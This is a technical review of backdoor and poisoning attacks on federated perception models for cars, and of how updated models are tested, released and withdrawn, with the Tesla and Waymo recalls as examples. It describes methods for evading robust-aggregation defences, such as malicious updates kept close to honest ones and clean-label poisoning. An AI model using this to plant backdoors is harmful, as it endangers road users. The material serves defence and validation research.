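A trigger can be less conspicuous than a red square in front of a car. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) uses objects unrelated to the model's task as triggers. It suggests that a tree or a house number could make a traffic-sign model give a wrong answer. The basic attack is fairly easy to detect because the unfamiliar images change the update a lot. An improved version keeps the malicious model close to an honest one, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time against FLAME and Multi-Krum. In that test the model classified small photographs and the triggers were handwritten digits, so nobody has yet shown that a real tree would work on a car's camera.

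The same paper offers a defence, BNGuard, which looks for clients with unusual averages in the first batch-normalisation layer. It worked well in tests, but those averages also depend on ordinary things such as brightness, so BNGuard could mistake a car that drives only at night for an attacker. The method also cannot work if the cars don't share their normalisation layers, as in FedBN.

*XFED* (2026) makes the attacker's task look easier, since it describes untargeted attackers who damage the model without coordinating. FLTrust, a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, stopped them in tests on shopping records but failed badly against FLStealth on driving images. A trusted dataset is therefore useful but does not guarantee protection.

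An attacker can poison the shared model with correctly labelled data. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects false safety messages between vehicles. The attackers altered some genuine messages to resemble false ones and left the label "genuine" in place. The model learned to accept similar false messages, while its accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed. The attack was more successful when more vehicles were compromised.

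Their defence looks for messages whose contents do not fit their label, then relabels or removes them. It kept the attack's success low without reducing ordinary accuracy. However, it runs on each vehicle before training, so an attacker who controls the vehicle's software could switch it off. Each message contained at most 22 numbers, such as position and speed, and checking whether a camera image fits its label is much harder.

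### How many cars could an attacker control?

Most of these experiments assume that an attacker controls 10 to 30% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because 25% of the clients for a phone app with a billion users would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% for false data and 0.01% for altered updates, which require breaking into each device. An attacker would have to buy or hack the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app, and could make more money by using that access to steal passwords.

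At these shares, untargeted attacks did limited harm even to plain averaging. On small photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with false data and to 82.9% with altered updates. On shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with false data and to 76.4% with altered updates. The paper's figures for handwriting are inconsistent, with losses of 2 and 10 points in the introduction but about 5 and 2 in the results. Simple defences, such as limiting the length of updates, kept the loss to 1 point or less. Capping the number of examples each client may contribute also works well against false data.

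The score used in these tests overstates how well plain averaging resists attack, because it is the highest accuracy reached at any time during training. A model that stops working in round 300 can keep its score from round 299. In the handwriting test, the server drew 50 of 34,000 clients per round, so if 0.01% of clients are malicious, it draws one about every 200 rounds. The paper acknowledges that a single altered update can stop plain averaging from learning anything further. The score is still reasonable for a manufacturer that saves the model after every round and can go back to a good one.

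*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also argues that studies with too many malicious clients misrepresent how well attacks work in practice. Researchers have not agreed on a realistic proportion of malicious clients. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) cites 0.01% to 10% as the range that researchers treat as practical.

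The argument applies well to cars if an attacker has to compromise them one at a time. In a fleet of 100,000, 0.01% is 10 cars, while the 10% in the Zenseact experiment would be 10,000. Cars are also far more expensive than the $25 phones in Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate.

Cars of the same model usually have the same computer and software, so a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely may expose all of them at once. The share of compromised cars could therefore be close to zero most of the time and very high once an attacker finds such a flaw. No averaging rule can protect the shared model when most of the cars send malicious updates.

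An attacker who controls 10,000 cars has more direct ways to cause harm than poisoning if the computer that runs the training also controls the brakes. If training runs on a separate computer, poisoning might be the attacker's only way to influence driving. A backdoor could also spread to cars the attacker never entered and remain after the manufacturer fixed the flaw that let the attacker in.

A low share of malicious cars is less reassuring about backdoors than about general damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and they acknowledge in an appendix that simple false labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. If 10 of 100,000 cars are malicious and the server draws 100 cars per round, a malicious car takes part in about 1% of rounds, or 10 in 1,000. Whether that is enough to plant a backdoor depends on how much the server limits each update and how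 quickly later training removes the backdoor. None of the driving studies cited here measured this.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely when the clients are data centres, because the participants have contracts and professional security staff. In an example with 50 organisations, they also found that false data from a few users had no effect. NVIDIA's platform has only two clients, so if an attacker took over one, the server could not tell from a disagreement which was honest. NVIDIA's rotation scheme also has no averaging step in which to apply a median or a trimmed mean, so its protection has to come from securing the data centres and testing the models.

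Sagduyu and colleagues model attack and defence as a game in which each side weighs the resources it uses against the chance of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without a defence and 20% with one, and on the same scale an attack uses resources worth 0.5 and a defence 0.12. Attacking is then worthwhile only if there is no defence, and defending only if there is an attack. In equilibrium the defender protects the system with probability (0.8 − 0.5)/0.6, or 50%, and the attacker attacks with probability 0.12/0.6, or 20%. Defences that use fewer resources therefore mean fewer attacks. The hard part for a car maker would be putting a crash on the same scale as the resources a defence uses.

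### Checking the software instead of the update

Remote attestation lets a server check that a car ran the right training program. An honest car that drove in snow passes this check however unusual its update is. Attestation therefore avoids the main weakness of outlier removal, which can discard such updates.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present such a system, Sentinel, in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. At the start of each round, the server sends every client a new random number. A protected part of the client's processor records the order in which the training program runs its steps and how it uses the data, weights, gradients and loss. It then signs this record together with the update and the random number, so the client cannot reuse an old report. The server checks the signature, compares the record with what the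 program should have done, and averages only the updates that pass. They built a version on Raspberry Pis and report that it used little extra time and memory.

Attestation suits cars better than it suits most devices, because the manufacturer chooses the processor and writes the software. It could make altered updates much harder to send. It would also help against fake cars, since each one would need a valid key from a genuine processor. But a flaw in the protected part of that processor would affect every car that uses the processor.

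Sentinel locks the training data once the program has loaded them, so it can detect changes made during training but not images or positions that were already false when they arrived. Zhang and colleagues state that it does not directly defend against physical attacks on sensors. Medam describes the same limit in messages between vehicles, where a valid certificate proves which car sent a warning but not that the warning is true. The backdoor in the Zenseact experiment needed only false images and path labels, so a car could train on them with genuine software and pass Sentinel's check.

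## How can testing show that an updated perception model is safe enough?

Testing can show that a release candidate makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the model already in the cars, at least in the situations the testers included. It cannot prove before release that fatal errors are rare enough, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A sensible order of tests begins with the cheapest:

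1. Engineers fix the version, so that every later result refers to the same model.
2. They run it on held-out data, meaning labelled recordings that played no part in training.
3. They compare its answers with the installed model's, case by case.
4. They let it drive in simulation.
5. They drive a real car with it on a closed test track.

Only a candidate that passes all of these should reach customers' cars, perhaps at first in shadow mode and then in stages.

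### Fixing the version

Testers have to pick the global model from one round, and scores can vary between rounds. The driving model in *FedE2E* scored 59.58 on a simulated driving test after three rounds, 58.32 after four and 60.35 after five. If engineers choose the best of 30 rounds by its score on a set of images, part of its lead is luck, so they need different images for the final test.

A model version includes the weights, the confidence threshold, the image preprocessing and the number format used on the car's chip, all of which can change what the model detects. Testers should therefore test the converted model that the car will run.

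### Why one average is not enough

Suppose 95% of the test frames show daytime driving and 5% show pedestrians at night. The table gives the share of frames each model handles correctly.

| | Share of frames | Installed model | Release candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 95% | 90% | 92% |
| Pedestrians at night | 5% | 80% | 60% |
| All frames | 100% | 89.5% | 90.4% |

The total improves by 0.9 points, but the candidate fails on twice as many night frames. Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, can similarly hide individual missed objects, according to *LFA* (2026), which studies how a car could notice its detector's errors while driving.

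The remedy is to score each condition separately and reject a candidate that does worse than the installed model in any important condition. Night scores are low partly because night images are hard, as Cherukuri and colleagues showed, so a gap between day and night scores does not by itself show that an update is faulty.

Testing by condition takes a lot of labelled data. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

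$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the detector finds all of 300 pedestrians at night, its nighttime miss rate is probably below 1%. Thirty frames of the same pedestrian count as little more than one trial, because they are nearly alike. The approximation is inaccurate for three test scenes, the number Verhoog and colleagues had for rainy nights in Singapore. By the exact formula, the failure rate could be as high as 63% even if the model handles all three.

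Four kinds of light, five of weather, ten regions and ten types of object make 2,000 combinations. Testing each combination on 300 labelled objects would take 600,000 objects. If engineers test all 2,000 at the usual 5% level, they should expect about 100 to look worse by chance, even if the candidate is no worse in any of them. They can retest those combinations on new recordings if they have any.

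### Errors the installed model did not make

Scores by condition can still hide changes within a condition. Suppose the installed model detects 9,000 of 10,000 objects and the candidate detects 9,200. The candidate may have gained 200 objects and lost none, or it may have gained 700 and lost 500. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the lost cases "negative flips" and measures their rate as

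$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\; \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right),$$

which counts the cases where the old answer was right and the new one is wrong, and divides by all $N$ cases. In the second version of the example the rate is 5%. For the planner in *ContinualDrive* that failed 19 scenarios it had previously passed, out of 56 in total, it is 34%.

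New errors deserve more attention than old ones of the same kind, because drivers who use the assistance system every day have learned roughly where it fails, and engineers have tuned the rest of the car's software around the old model's weaknesses. An update can also make the model less robust without changing its answers on ordinary test images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model may fail on deliberately altered inputs that the old one handled correctly.

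Only the cases on which the models disagree help to decide which is better. If the candidate is right in 20 of 32 such cases, that is weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would split at least that unevenly about one time in five.

Many flips are trivial, such as a confidence that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in one frame. The number of consecutive misses usually matters more. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker, which remembers objects between frames, loses the car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10% of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion. But real misses cluster, because whatever hides the car in one frame usually hides it in the next. Two models that each miss 10% of frames can therefore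 pose very different risks.

### Weighing errors by their danger

A standard score treats a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane like a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, propose weighting a miss by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the object. For an object moving at constant speed, their equations reduce to

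$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing in on the object, $R$ is the distance and $t$ is the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, a stationary object 50 metres ahead requires braking at 2.5 m/s², which is quite gentle. At 20 metres it requires 7.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop. At 10 metres the formula gives about 20 m/s², more than the tyres can deliver, so the method records its maximum of 10. The score for a miss is the highest value reached while the object remains undetected.

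Detections of objects that do not exist need a separate measure because the danger is unnecessary braking. In one recording, a false detection lasted 19 seconds, and responding to it would have slowed the car by a total of 26 km/h. Across two public datasets, 65 to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. Engineers could examine the remaining errors first.

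The method checks whether a collision is physically possible but doesn't account for lanes, so it may flag a car that is safely passing in the opposite direction. It also measures only the effort needed to avoid a crash, not who would be hurt. *EPSM* (2025) adds the severity of the possible collision, and *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a danger measure for road users such as pedestrians.

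Errors in a box's position can also be dangerous. Two predicted boxes may overlap a stopped lorry equally well, but one that leaves out the lorry's near end makes the gap look longer than it is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) therefore checks whether the prediction covers the side of the object that faces the car, and compares its measure with collision rates in simulated driving. This comparison matters because a safety score is only useful if it predicts how often cars crash.

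### Why low prediction error need not mean good driving

All the tests described so far are open-loop, meaning that the model's outputs don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, the outputs affect how the car moves and therefore what its cameras record next.

If a path predictor errs by 5 centimetres to the right in every half-second step, an open-loop test on a recording shows a constant 5-centimetre error. This is because each new image comes from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, where the model's output steers the car, the car would be a metre off after 10 seconds unless the model corrected itself, and the model may never have trained on images from that far off course. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop scores often penalise acceptable alternatives to what the driver did and usually leave out other road users'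 reactions. Closed-loop results, however, depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a planned path into steering, as well as on the model.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for models that had been through both open-loop and closed-loop tests. For seven models, the rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with better driving. The model with the lowest error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the weak correlation fits an earlier finding they cite, in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

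Open-loop scores that also count collisions, departures from the road and progress predicted the closed-loop driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The rankings still differed, and one model came third in the open-loop test but fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say that the version of the test they used leaves speed out of the driving score, so the cause is unclear.

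### A federated model in closed-loop simulation

*FedE2E* (November 2026) is one of the few papers to report full scores from closed-loop tests of federated driving models. Its network computes steering and acceleration directly from camera images, speed and a navigation command, with no separate perception stage. In the basic version, three clients each train a model on driving from a different simulated town and upload it once. The server then trains a new model on its own data from a fourth town, using the clients' models as teachers. The longer version follows this with four rounds of ordinary federated averaging.

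The test is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RC}_i \prod_j p_{ij},$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor for an infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route after hitting a pedestrian and running a red light scores 35. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction.

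| Training | Rounds | Driving score | Success rate | Average route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 1 | 7.05 | 0% | 8.5% |
| FedE2E | 1 | 55.85 | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| FedE2E | 2 | 56.84 | 21.2% | 77.2% |
| Federated averaging | 5 | 58.54 | 25.0% | 78.2% |
| FedE2E | 5 | 60.35 | 27.0% | 79.5% |
| Central | – | 63.30 | 29.2% | 80.1% |

With one round, *FedE2E* far outperforms plain averaging, which probably fails because the clients train for 80 passes before the single averaging step. After five rounds, its lead is just 1.8 points, and the results for plain averaging vary by about 1.4 points between repeated runs. The method is therefore most useful when companies can share their models only once.

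The second round shows why one number is not enough. The driving score rose by a point, but the success rate fell by 3.5 points. The car got further along its routes but committed more infractions. Plain averaging after one round had the best infraction record of all because its car barely moved.

None of these models is close to ready for the road. A car that finished every route but hit one vehicle on each would score 60, about the same as *FedE2E* after five rounds. In the emergency-braking scenarios, the one-round model succeeded 28% of the time and the centrally trained one 33%, so federated training is not the main problem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues list other designs with driving scores of up to 89.15 and success rates of about 70%. Comparing scores from different papers requires care, though, because one model they cite scored 65.89 or 73.86 depending on how the rules treated slow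 driving.

Testers can also use a simulator just to supply images for detector tests, without evaluating the driving. HABES's *A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes ten simulated cars in CARLA that trained YOLOv8 detectors together. The researchers found that combining updates made detection more stable and consistent across the cars. However, detectors that give consistent results could still all miss the same object, such as a pole.

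Simulated images may be easier or harder than real ones. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) instead inserted pedestrians and cars into real driving images. An ordinary detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects, yet some driving models did not brake for them. The objects' artificial look probably doesn't fully explain this, because the models that use a single frame also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles. Engineers therefore have to test the whole chain from camera to brakes. The result does not show that a planner would ignore a detected object that it received, because the detector was not part of the driving models.

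### The test track

Track tests include the real camera with its glare and dirt, the delay of the car's own computer, and brakes on a wet surface, all of which a simulator can only approximate. Engineers can pull a dummy pedestrian across the road at night and repeat the run with the installed model. Researchers rarely test federated detectors in real cars, and Cherukuri and colleagues cite safety, regulation and cost as reasons.

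Track tests always involve a small number of runs. Sixty runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below about 5% for that dummy on that track. Track tests are more useful for checking the simulator. If the simulated car and the real one brake at nearly the same point in 60 matched runs, the thousands of simulated runs that nobody can repeat on the track are more believable.

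### Why driving cannot prove each update safe

The same $3/n$ rule explains why manufacturers cannot settle the matter by driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, used the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fully autonomous car is no worse, its maker would need

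$$n \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. That is the most favourable case. If one death occurred, even by bad luck, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Stronger claims require far more miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise must be based on about 96 deaths. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, having an 80% chance of demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so their failure-free distances are much shorter, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need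 other methods, including simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

These figures apply to one unchanged system, so frequent updates make the problem worse. The 100-car fleet covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the manufacturer changed the model monthly, each version would drive barely far enough for the crash comparison and less than half as far as the injury comparison requires. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have three or four reported crashes in that distance, so it would very probably fail the no-crash test. Covering 275 million miles in a month would take about 15,000 cars driving day and night. Customers' cars can cover such distances, but only after the manufacturer has installed the model in them.

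Miles driven with the old model still provide some evidence about the new model's safety if the two behave the same way, and the case-by-case comparison helps show whether they do. But if the models agree on 99.9% of cases, the other 0.1% may well include the rare situations that lead to deaths, and the old miles provide little evidence of how the new model handles those.

Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is for cars that drive themselves everywhere. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can correct some errors, so the perception model's failure rate alone does not determine how often the car crashes. The number of miles needed also depends on the claim being tested, since showing that a new model has not doubled the rate of hard braking takes far less driving than showing that it has not increased deaths.

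### Testing without the training data

Most of this applies equally to a centrally trained model, but federated training makes testing harder because the testers cannot look at the training data. If a centrally trained detector misses cyclists in snow, an engineer can search the training images for such cyclists and check whether there were too few or the labels were wrong. Nobody at the company can do this when the clients are cars, but local engineers can when the clients are data centres, as long as they are allowed to describe what they find to colleagues abroad.

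The testers also cannot be sure that their held-out data are independent of the training data. A development car may have filmed a junction that also appears in the footage hundreds of customers' cars trained on. A model that has effectively memorised the junction would do well there and worse elsewhere. One remedy would be to reserve some districts for testing and program the customers' cars not to train on anything they film there.

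Cars could report how many night frames or cyclists they trained on, and secure aggregation could hide each car's numbers. But if the cars label their own images with a model that never detects wheelchair users, the reported count of wheelchair users will be zero even if some appear in the images.

Sending the candidate to cars that took no part in training, one of the options Avent and colleagues describe, allows testing on a much wider range of roads. The labels are again a problem, because if they come from the installed model, the test measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes. Suppose 100 pedestrians pass a car, the installed model detects 90 of them, and the car uses those 90 boxes as the right answers. A candidate that detects all 100 is scored as having made ten false detections, so its precision is 90%, while an exact copy of the installed model gets a perfect score.

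Disagreements are still worth collecting because they show where a person should look. But the car has to upload the images for a person to see them, which gives up some of the privacy that federated learning was meant to preserve. The car might instead use later images to label earlier ones, since a pedestrian who covers a few pixels at 80 metres is much clearer at 15. This would catch objects that the model detects late but not those it never detects. An attacker who controls a car could also send false test results, just as they could send false updates.

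A manufacturer therefore still needs its own test recordings with human-checked labels. Its development cars can make these recordings on the kinds of road where customers drive, even if the manufacturer never learns exactly what the customers' cars filmed.

### Searching for a backdoor

Ordinary test images don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so testers need other ways to look for backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes two main ways to inspect a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. Trigger inversion, arguably the programme's most successful approach, searches for an image pattern that makes the model misbehave.

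Object detectors are harder to search than models that give each image one label. A trigger may make an object disappear, change its class, move its box or create an object from nothing, and a detector may consider more than 8,000 candidate boxes per image. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN* (2024), narrow the search:

- They look for pairs of classes that a backdoor might connect, such as a stop sign that becomes a speed limit sign, using small differences that poisoning leaves in the model's behaviour.
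- They place a patch near an object of the first class and adjust its shape and colour, step by step, to make the detector give the wrong answer. They treat a moved box as one box that vanishes and another that appears, which avoids a separate search for every possible shift.
- They check whether the finished patch causes the error reliably and with high confidence. If it does, they flag the model.

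The method took about seven minutes per model in a competition on detectors with four kinds of backdoor. It needs the model's weights and typically 20 clean images per class, both of which a car maker has. In the competition it scored an AUC of 0.926, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The next-best method scored 0.763, and the best weight analysis scored 0.694.

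This success depends on the trigger fitting the pattern the method looks for. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested backdoors in which one trigger affects every object in the scene. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, including all the backdoored ones. Half the models in each test were clean, so its accuracy was 50%. ODSCAN assumes that a trigger affects nearby objects and links two particular classes, and these attacks fit neither assumption.

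Their own method, DistScan, checks how often a detector predicts each class instead of looking for a trigger. It counts the classes of the detector's candidate boxes on clean images, before the software removes duplicates, and compares each class's share with its share in the training data. If 20% of the training objects were pedestrians but only 10% of the candidate boxes are, poisoning may have shifted the model. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%, but the researchers set the alarm threshold for each test to the value that worked best on the same models. On further attacks and detector designs, its average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

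DistScan is poorly suited to a federated fleet because it needs to know how often each class occurred in the training data. The cars would have to report those counts, but their labels may be wrong, and an attacker could falsify the reports. Uneven participation and client drift might also shift a clean model's predictions enough to cause false alarms.

Both studies also concern attackers who control the whole training process. In a federation, the server averages a malicious update with honest ones, which could weaken the backdoor. Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept only backdoors that nearly destroyed detection when the trigger appeared, so their results may not apply to subtler backdoors. Garg and colleagues' backdoor raised their path predictor's average error by only about 10%. Neither method applies directly to that model, which predicts positions and has no object classes. *ODPure* (2026),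 which tries to remove triggers from images before a detector processes them, notes that defences for detectors are much less developed than those for image classifiers.

An alarm would also be hard to interpret. Suppose one release candidate in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoors but flags 5% of clean models. The scanner would raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 candidates, and only about one would be for a backdoored model. Some of the others may still point to genuine faults. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" triggers from shortcuts in ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. If a harmless-looking patch makes the model miss pedestrians, the manufacturer should not release it, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

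Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely. It is safer to discard the candidate model and restart from one trained before the attack. To do that, the manufacturer has to know in which round the attack began.

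## How should an update be released, watched and withdrawn?

A release candidate that has passed its tests can first run in customers' cars without controlling them. The manufacturer can then let it drive a small part of the fleet, and install it in the rest if no serious fault appears. Restoring the old model in the cars is fairly quick, but the global model on the server still contains whatever caused the fault.

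### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the car runs the new model alongside the installed one but does not act on the new model's output. Tesla did this with a vision network in customers' cars, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Engineers compared the network's output with the old network's output, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour. Comparing the two models can reveal a cyclist that only the installed one detects. If both miss the cyclist, the driver's braking may be the only sign of the error, and drivers brake for many other reasons.

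A car cannot send back every disagreement, so engineers write triggers, which are rules for what to record. Tesla's team found more than 200, including mismatched detections between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes other triggers that respond to a signal passing a limit, as in a crash, or to a particular kind of object. A car can also compare a scene with what the dataset already contains, to avoid uploading familiar scenes such as a clear motorway. Engineers then retrain the network, test it and put it back in shadow mode. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes this loop at Tesla.

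Sending video clips to the manufacturer undoes part of the privacy gain from federated learning. If 10,000 cars each send one ten-second clip a day, the manufacturer receives about 28 hours of street video daily. People may watch it, since human annotators helped label the images that Tesla's triggers collected, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that shadow mode can instead supply examples for federated training inside the car. The video then stays in the car, but the car has to determine by itself which model was right. A car could also send only counts of each kind of disagreement, which would show engineers how often the models differ but not why.

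Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the new model had been driving. If the model mistakes a shadow on a motorway for an obstacle, the log contains the false detection, but the car never brakes, so nobody learns whether the car behind would have stopped in time. *Overview of HAD validation and passive HAD* (Koenig, Witzlsperger and colleagues, 2018) calls this the open-loop problem and proposes continuing the recorded scene in a simulation. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the software works out what the surrounding drivers intended, then simulates how they would react to the new system. The reliability of the result depends on how realistic those simulated drivers are.

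### Staged release

Only a model that controls cars can show how traffic responds to it, so the first group should be small. In a fleet of one million cars, a first group of 1% that drives 30 miles a day covers 300,000 miles daily. If a fault appears at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of at least one occurrence in $m$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rm}.$$

For a fault that appears once per million miles, ten days of driving give $rm = 3$ and a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. The table also covers other rates and shows how many times each fault would occur if the manufacturer had installed the model in every car at once.

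| Fault appears once per | Chance of appearing in the first group within 10 days | Expected occurrences in the whole fleet in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 million miles | 95% | 300 |
| 10 million miles | 26% | 30 |
| 100 million miles | 3% | 3 |

The rate in the last row is close to the death rate on American roads that Kalra and Paddock used. Releasing an update to a small first group therefore limits the harm from frequent faults but provides almost no evidence about deaths.

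Someone also has to report the fault. If drivers report only one occurrence in five, reaching a 95% chance of a report takes 50 days instead of ten. The group should include every region and hardware version, because a million miles in Arizona, or in Sweden in July, will not expose a fault that occurs only in snow. Cars still running the old model are a useful comparison, since they drive in the same weather on the same days. If the first group does well, a second stage with 10% of the fleet covers as many miles in one day as the first group did in ten.

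### Signing, records and the way back

Before release, the manufacturer signs the update with a secret key. The signature depends on the whole file, so a car that checks it with the matching public key can refuse a file that someone altered on the way. A signature does not make the model safe, because the manufacturer can unknowingly sign a global model that contains a backdoor.

The manufacturer also needs a record of which model, surrounding software and hardware each car has, so that it can find the affected cars. For a federated model, the record should include the training round that produced the model and the cars that took part in each round. Secure aggregation still allows this, because it hides the contents of each car's update but not which car sent it.

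A car that keeps the previous model in a second storage area can return to it without a large download. It should switch only while parked, and the old model must still work with the rest of the software. Cars often refuse older versions to stop an attacker from reinstalling one with a known flaw, so the manufacturer has to authorise the return explicitly. A car can return on its own if the new model fails to start. If a fault shows only across many cars, the company has to decide on the return and connect to each car.

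Engineers should set the conditions for withdrawal before release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. If the installed model brakes for no reason once per 100,000 miles, the first group would have about three false brakings a day and would reach a threshold of ten by chance on about one day in 900. If the new model brakes falsely five times as often, the group has a 93% chance of reaching ten on any given day. If the rate only doubles, the chance is 8%, so engineers should also watch the running total, which would be about 60 after ten days instead of 30. One collision with a pedestrian whom the new model missed should be enough to halt the rollout.

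### Tesla's release of October 2021

Two recalls show how quickly faults are found in practice. In each case, a software update had delivered the fault to thousands of cars, though neither involved federated learning.

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to cars in the early-access programme for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The update had introduced a communication fault between two chips that occurred when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly, which could produce incorrect speed estimates for other vehicles and make the car brake.

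Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening and began sending out a fix on Monday morning. When Tesla filed the report on 29 October, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected software. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

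At 30 miles a day, 11,704 cars would cover about 350,000 miles daily, close to the first group in the example. Since reports came in by the next morning, the fault was probably far more common than once per million miles. The limited release probably spared most of Tesla's other customers, since Dynamically Typed put the fleet at a million cars that year. But customers found the fault, and testing the networks on recorded images would probably have missed it, because the error was in how the chips worked together and not in what the networks had learned. The quick response also created a safety risk, because it left some cars without emergency braking, which they might have needed that day.

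### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took weeks to find a rarer fault. Its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and move it.

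Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The company decided to issue an urgent fix on 30 October and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last car received it 56 days after the first known case. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles and led to 12 known traffic citations but no collisions. Media reports had prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

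Waymo owns and monitors all these cars, so slow communication with customers does not explain the delay. A car meets a stopped school bus far less often than it wakes from standby, and a single case can look like an isolated mistake. Replaying school-bus scenes with the old and new software might have caught the error earlier. The fault first appeared with the August release, so going back to the previous version might also have stopped it, though Waymo would have lost the release's other changes.

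Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed the fix. On 9 November 2026, the regulator announced that it was investigating whether the fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The fix may still have helped, because the cars had driven for about two months with the faulty release and for almost a year since. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Even so, a manufacturer should monitor a repair as closely as the original release.

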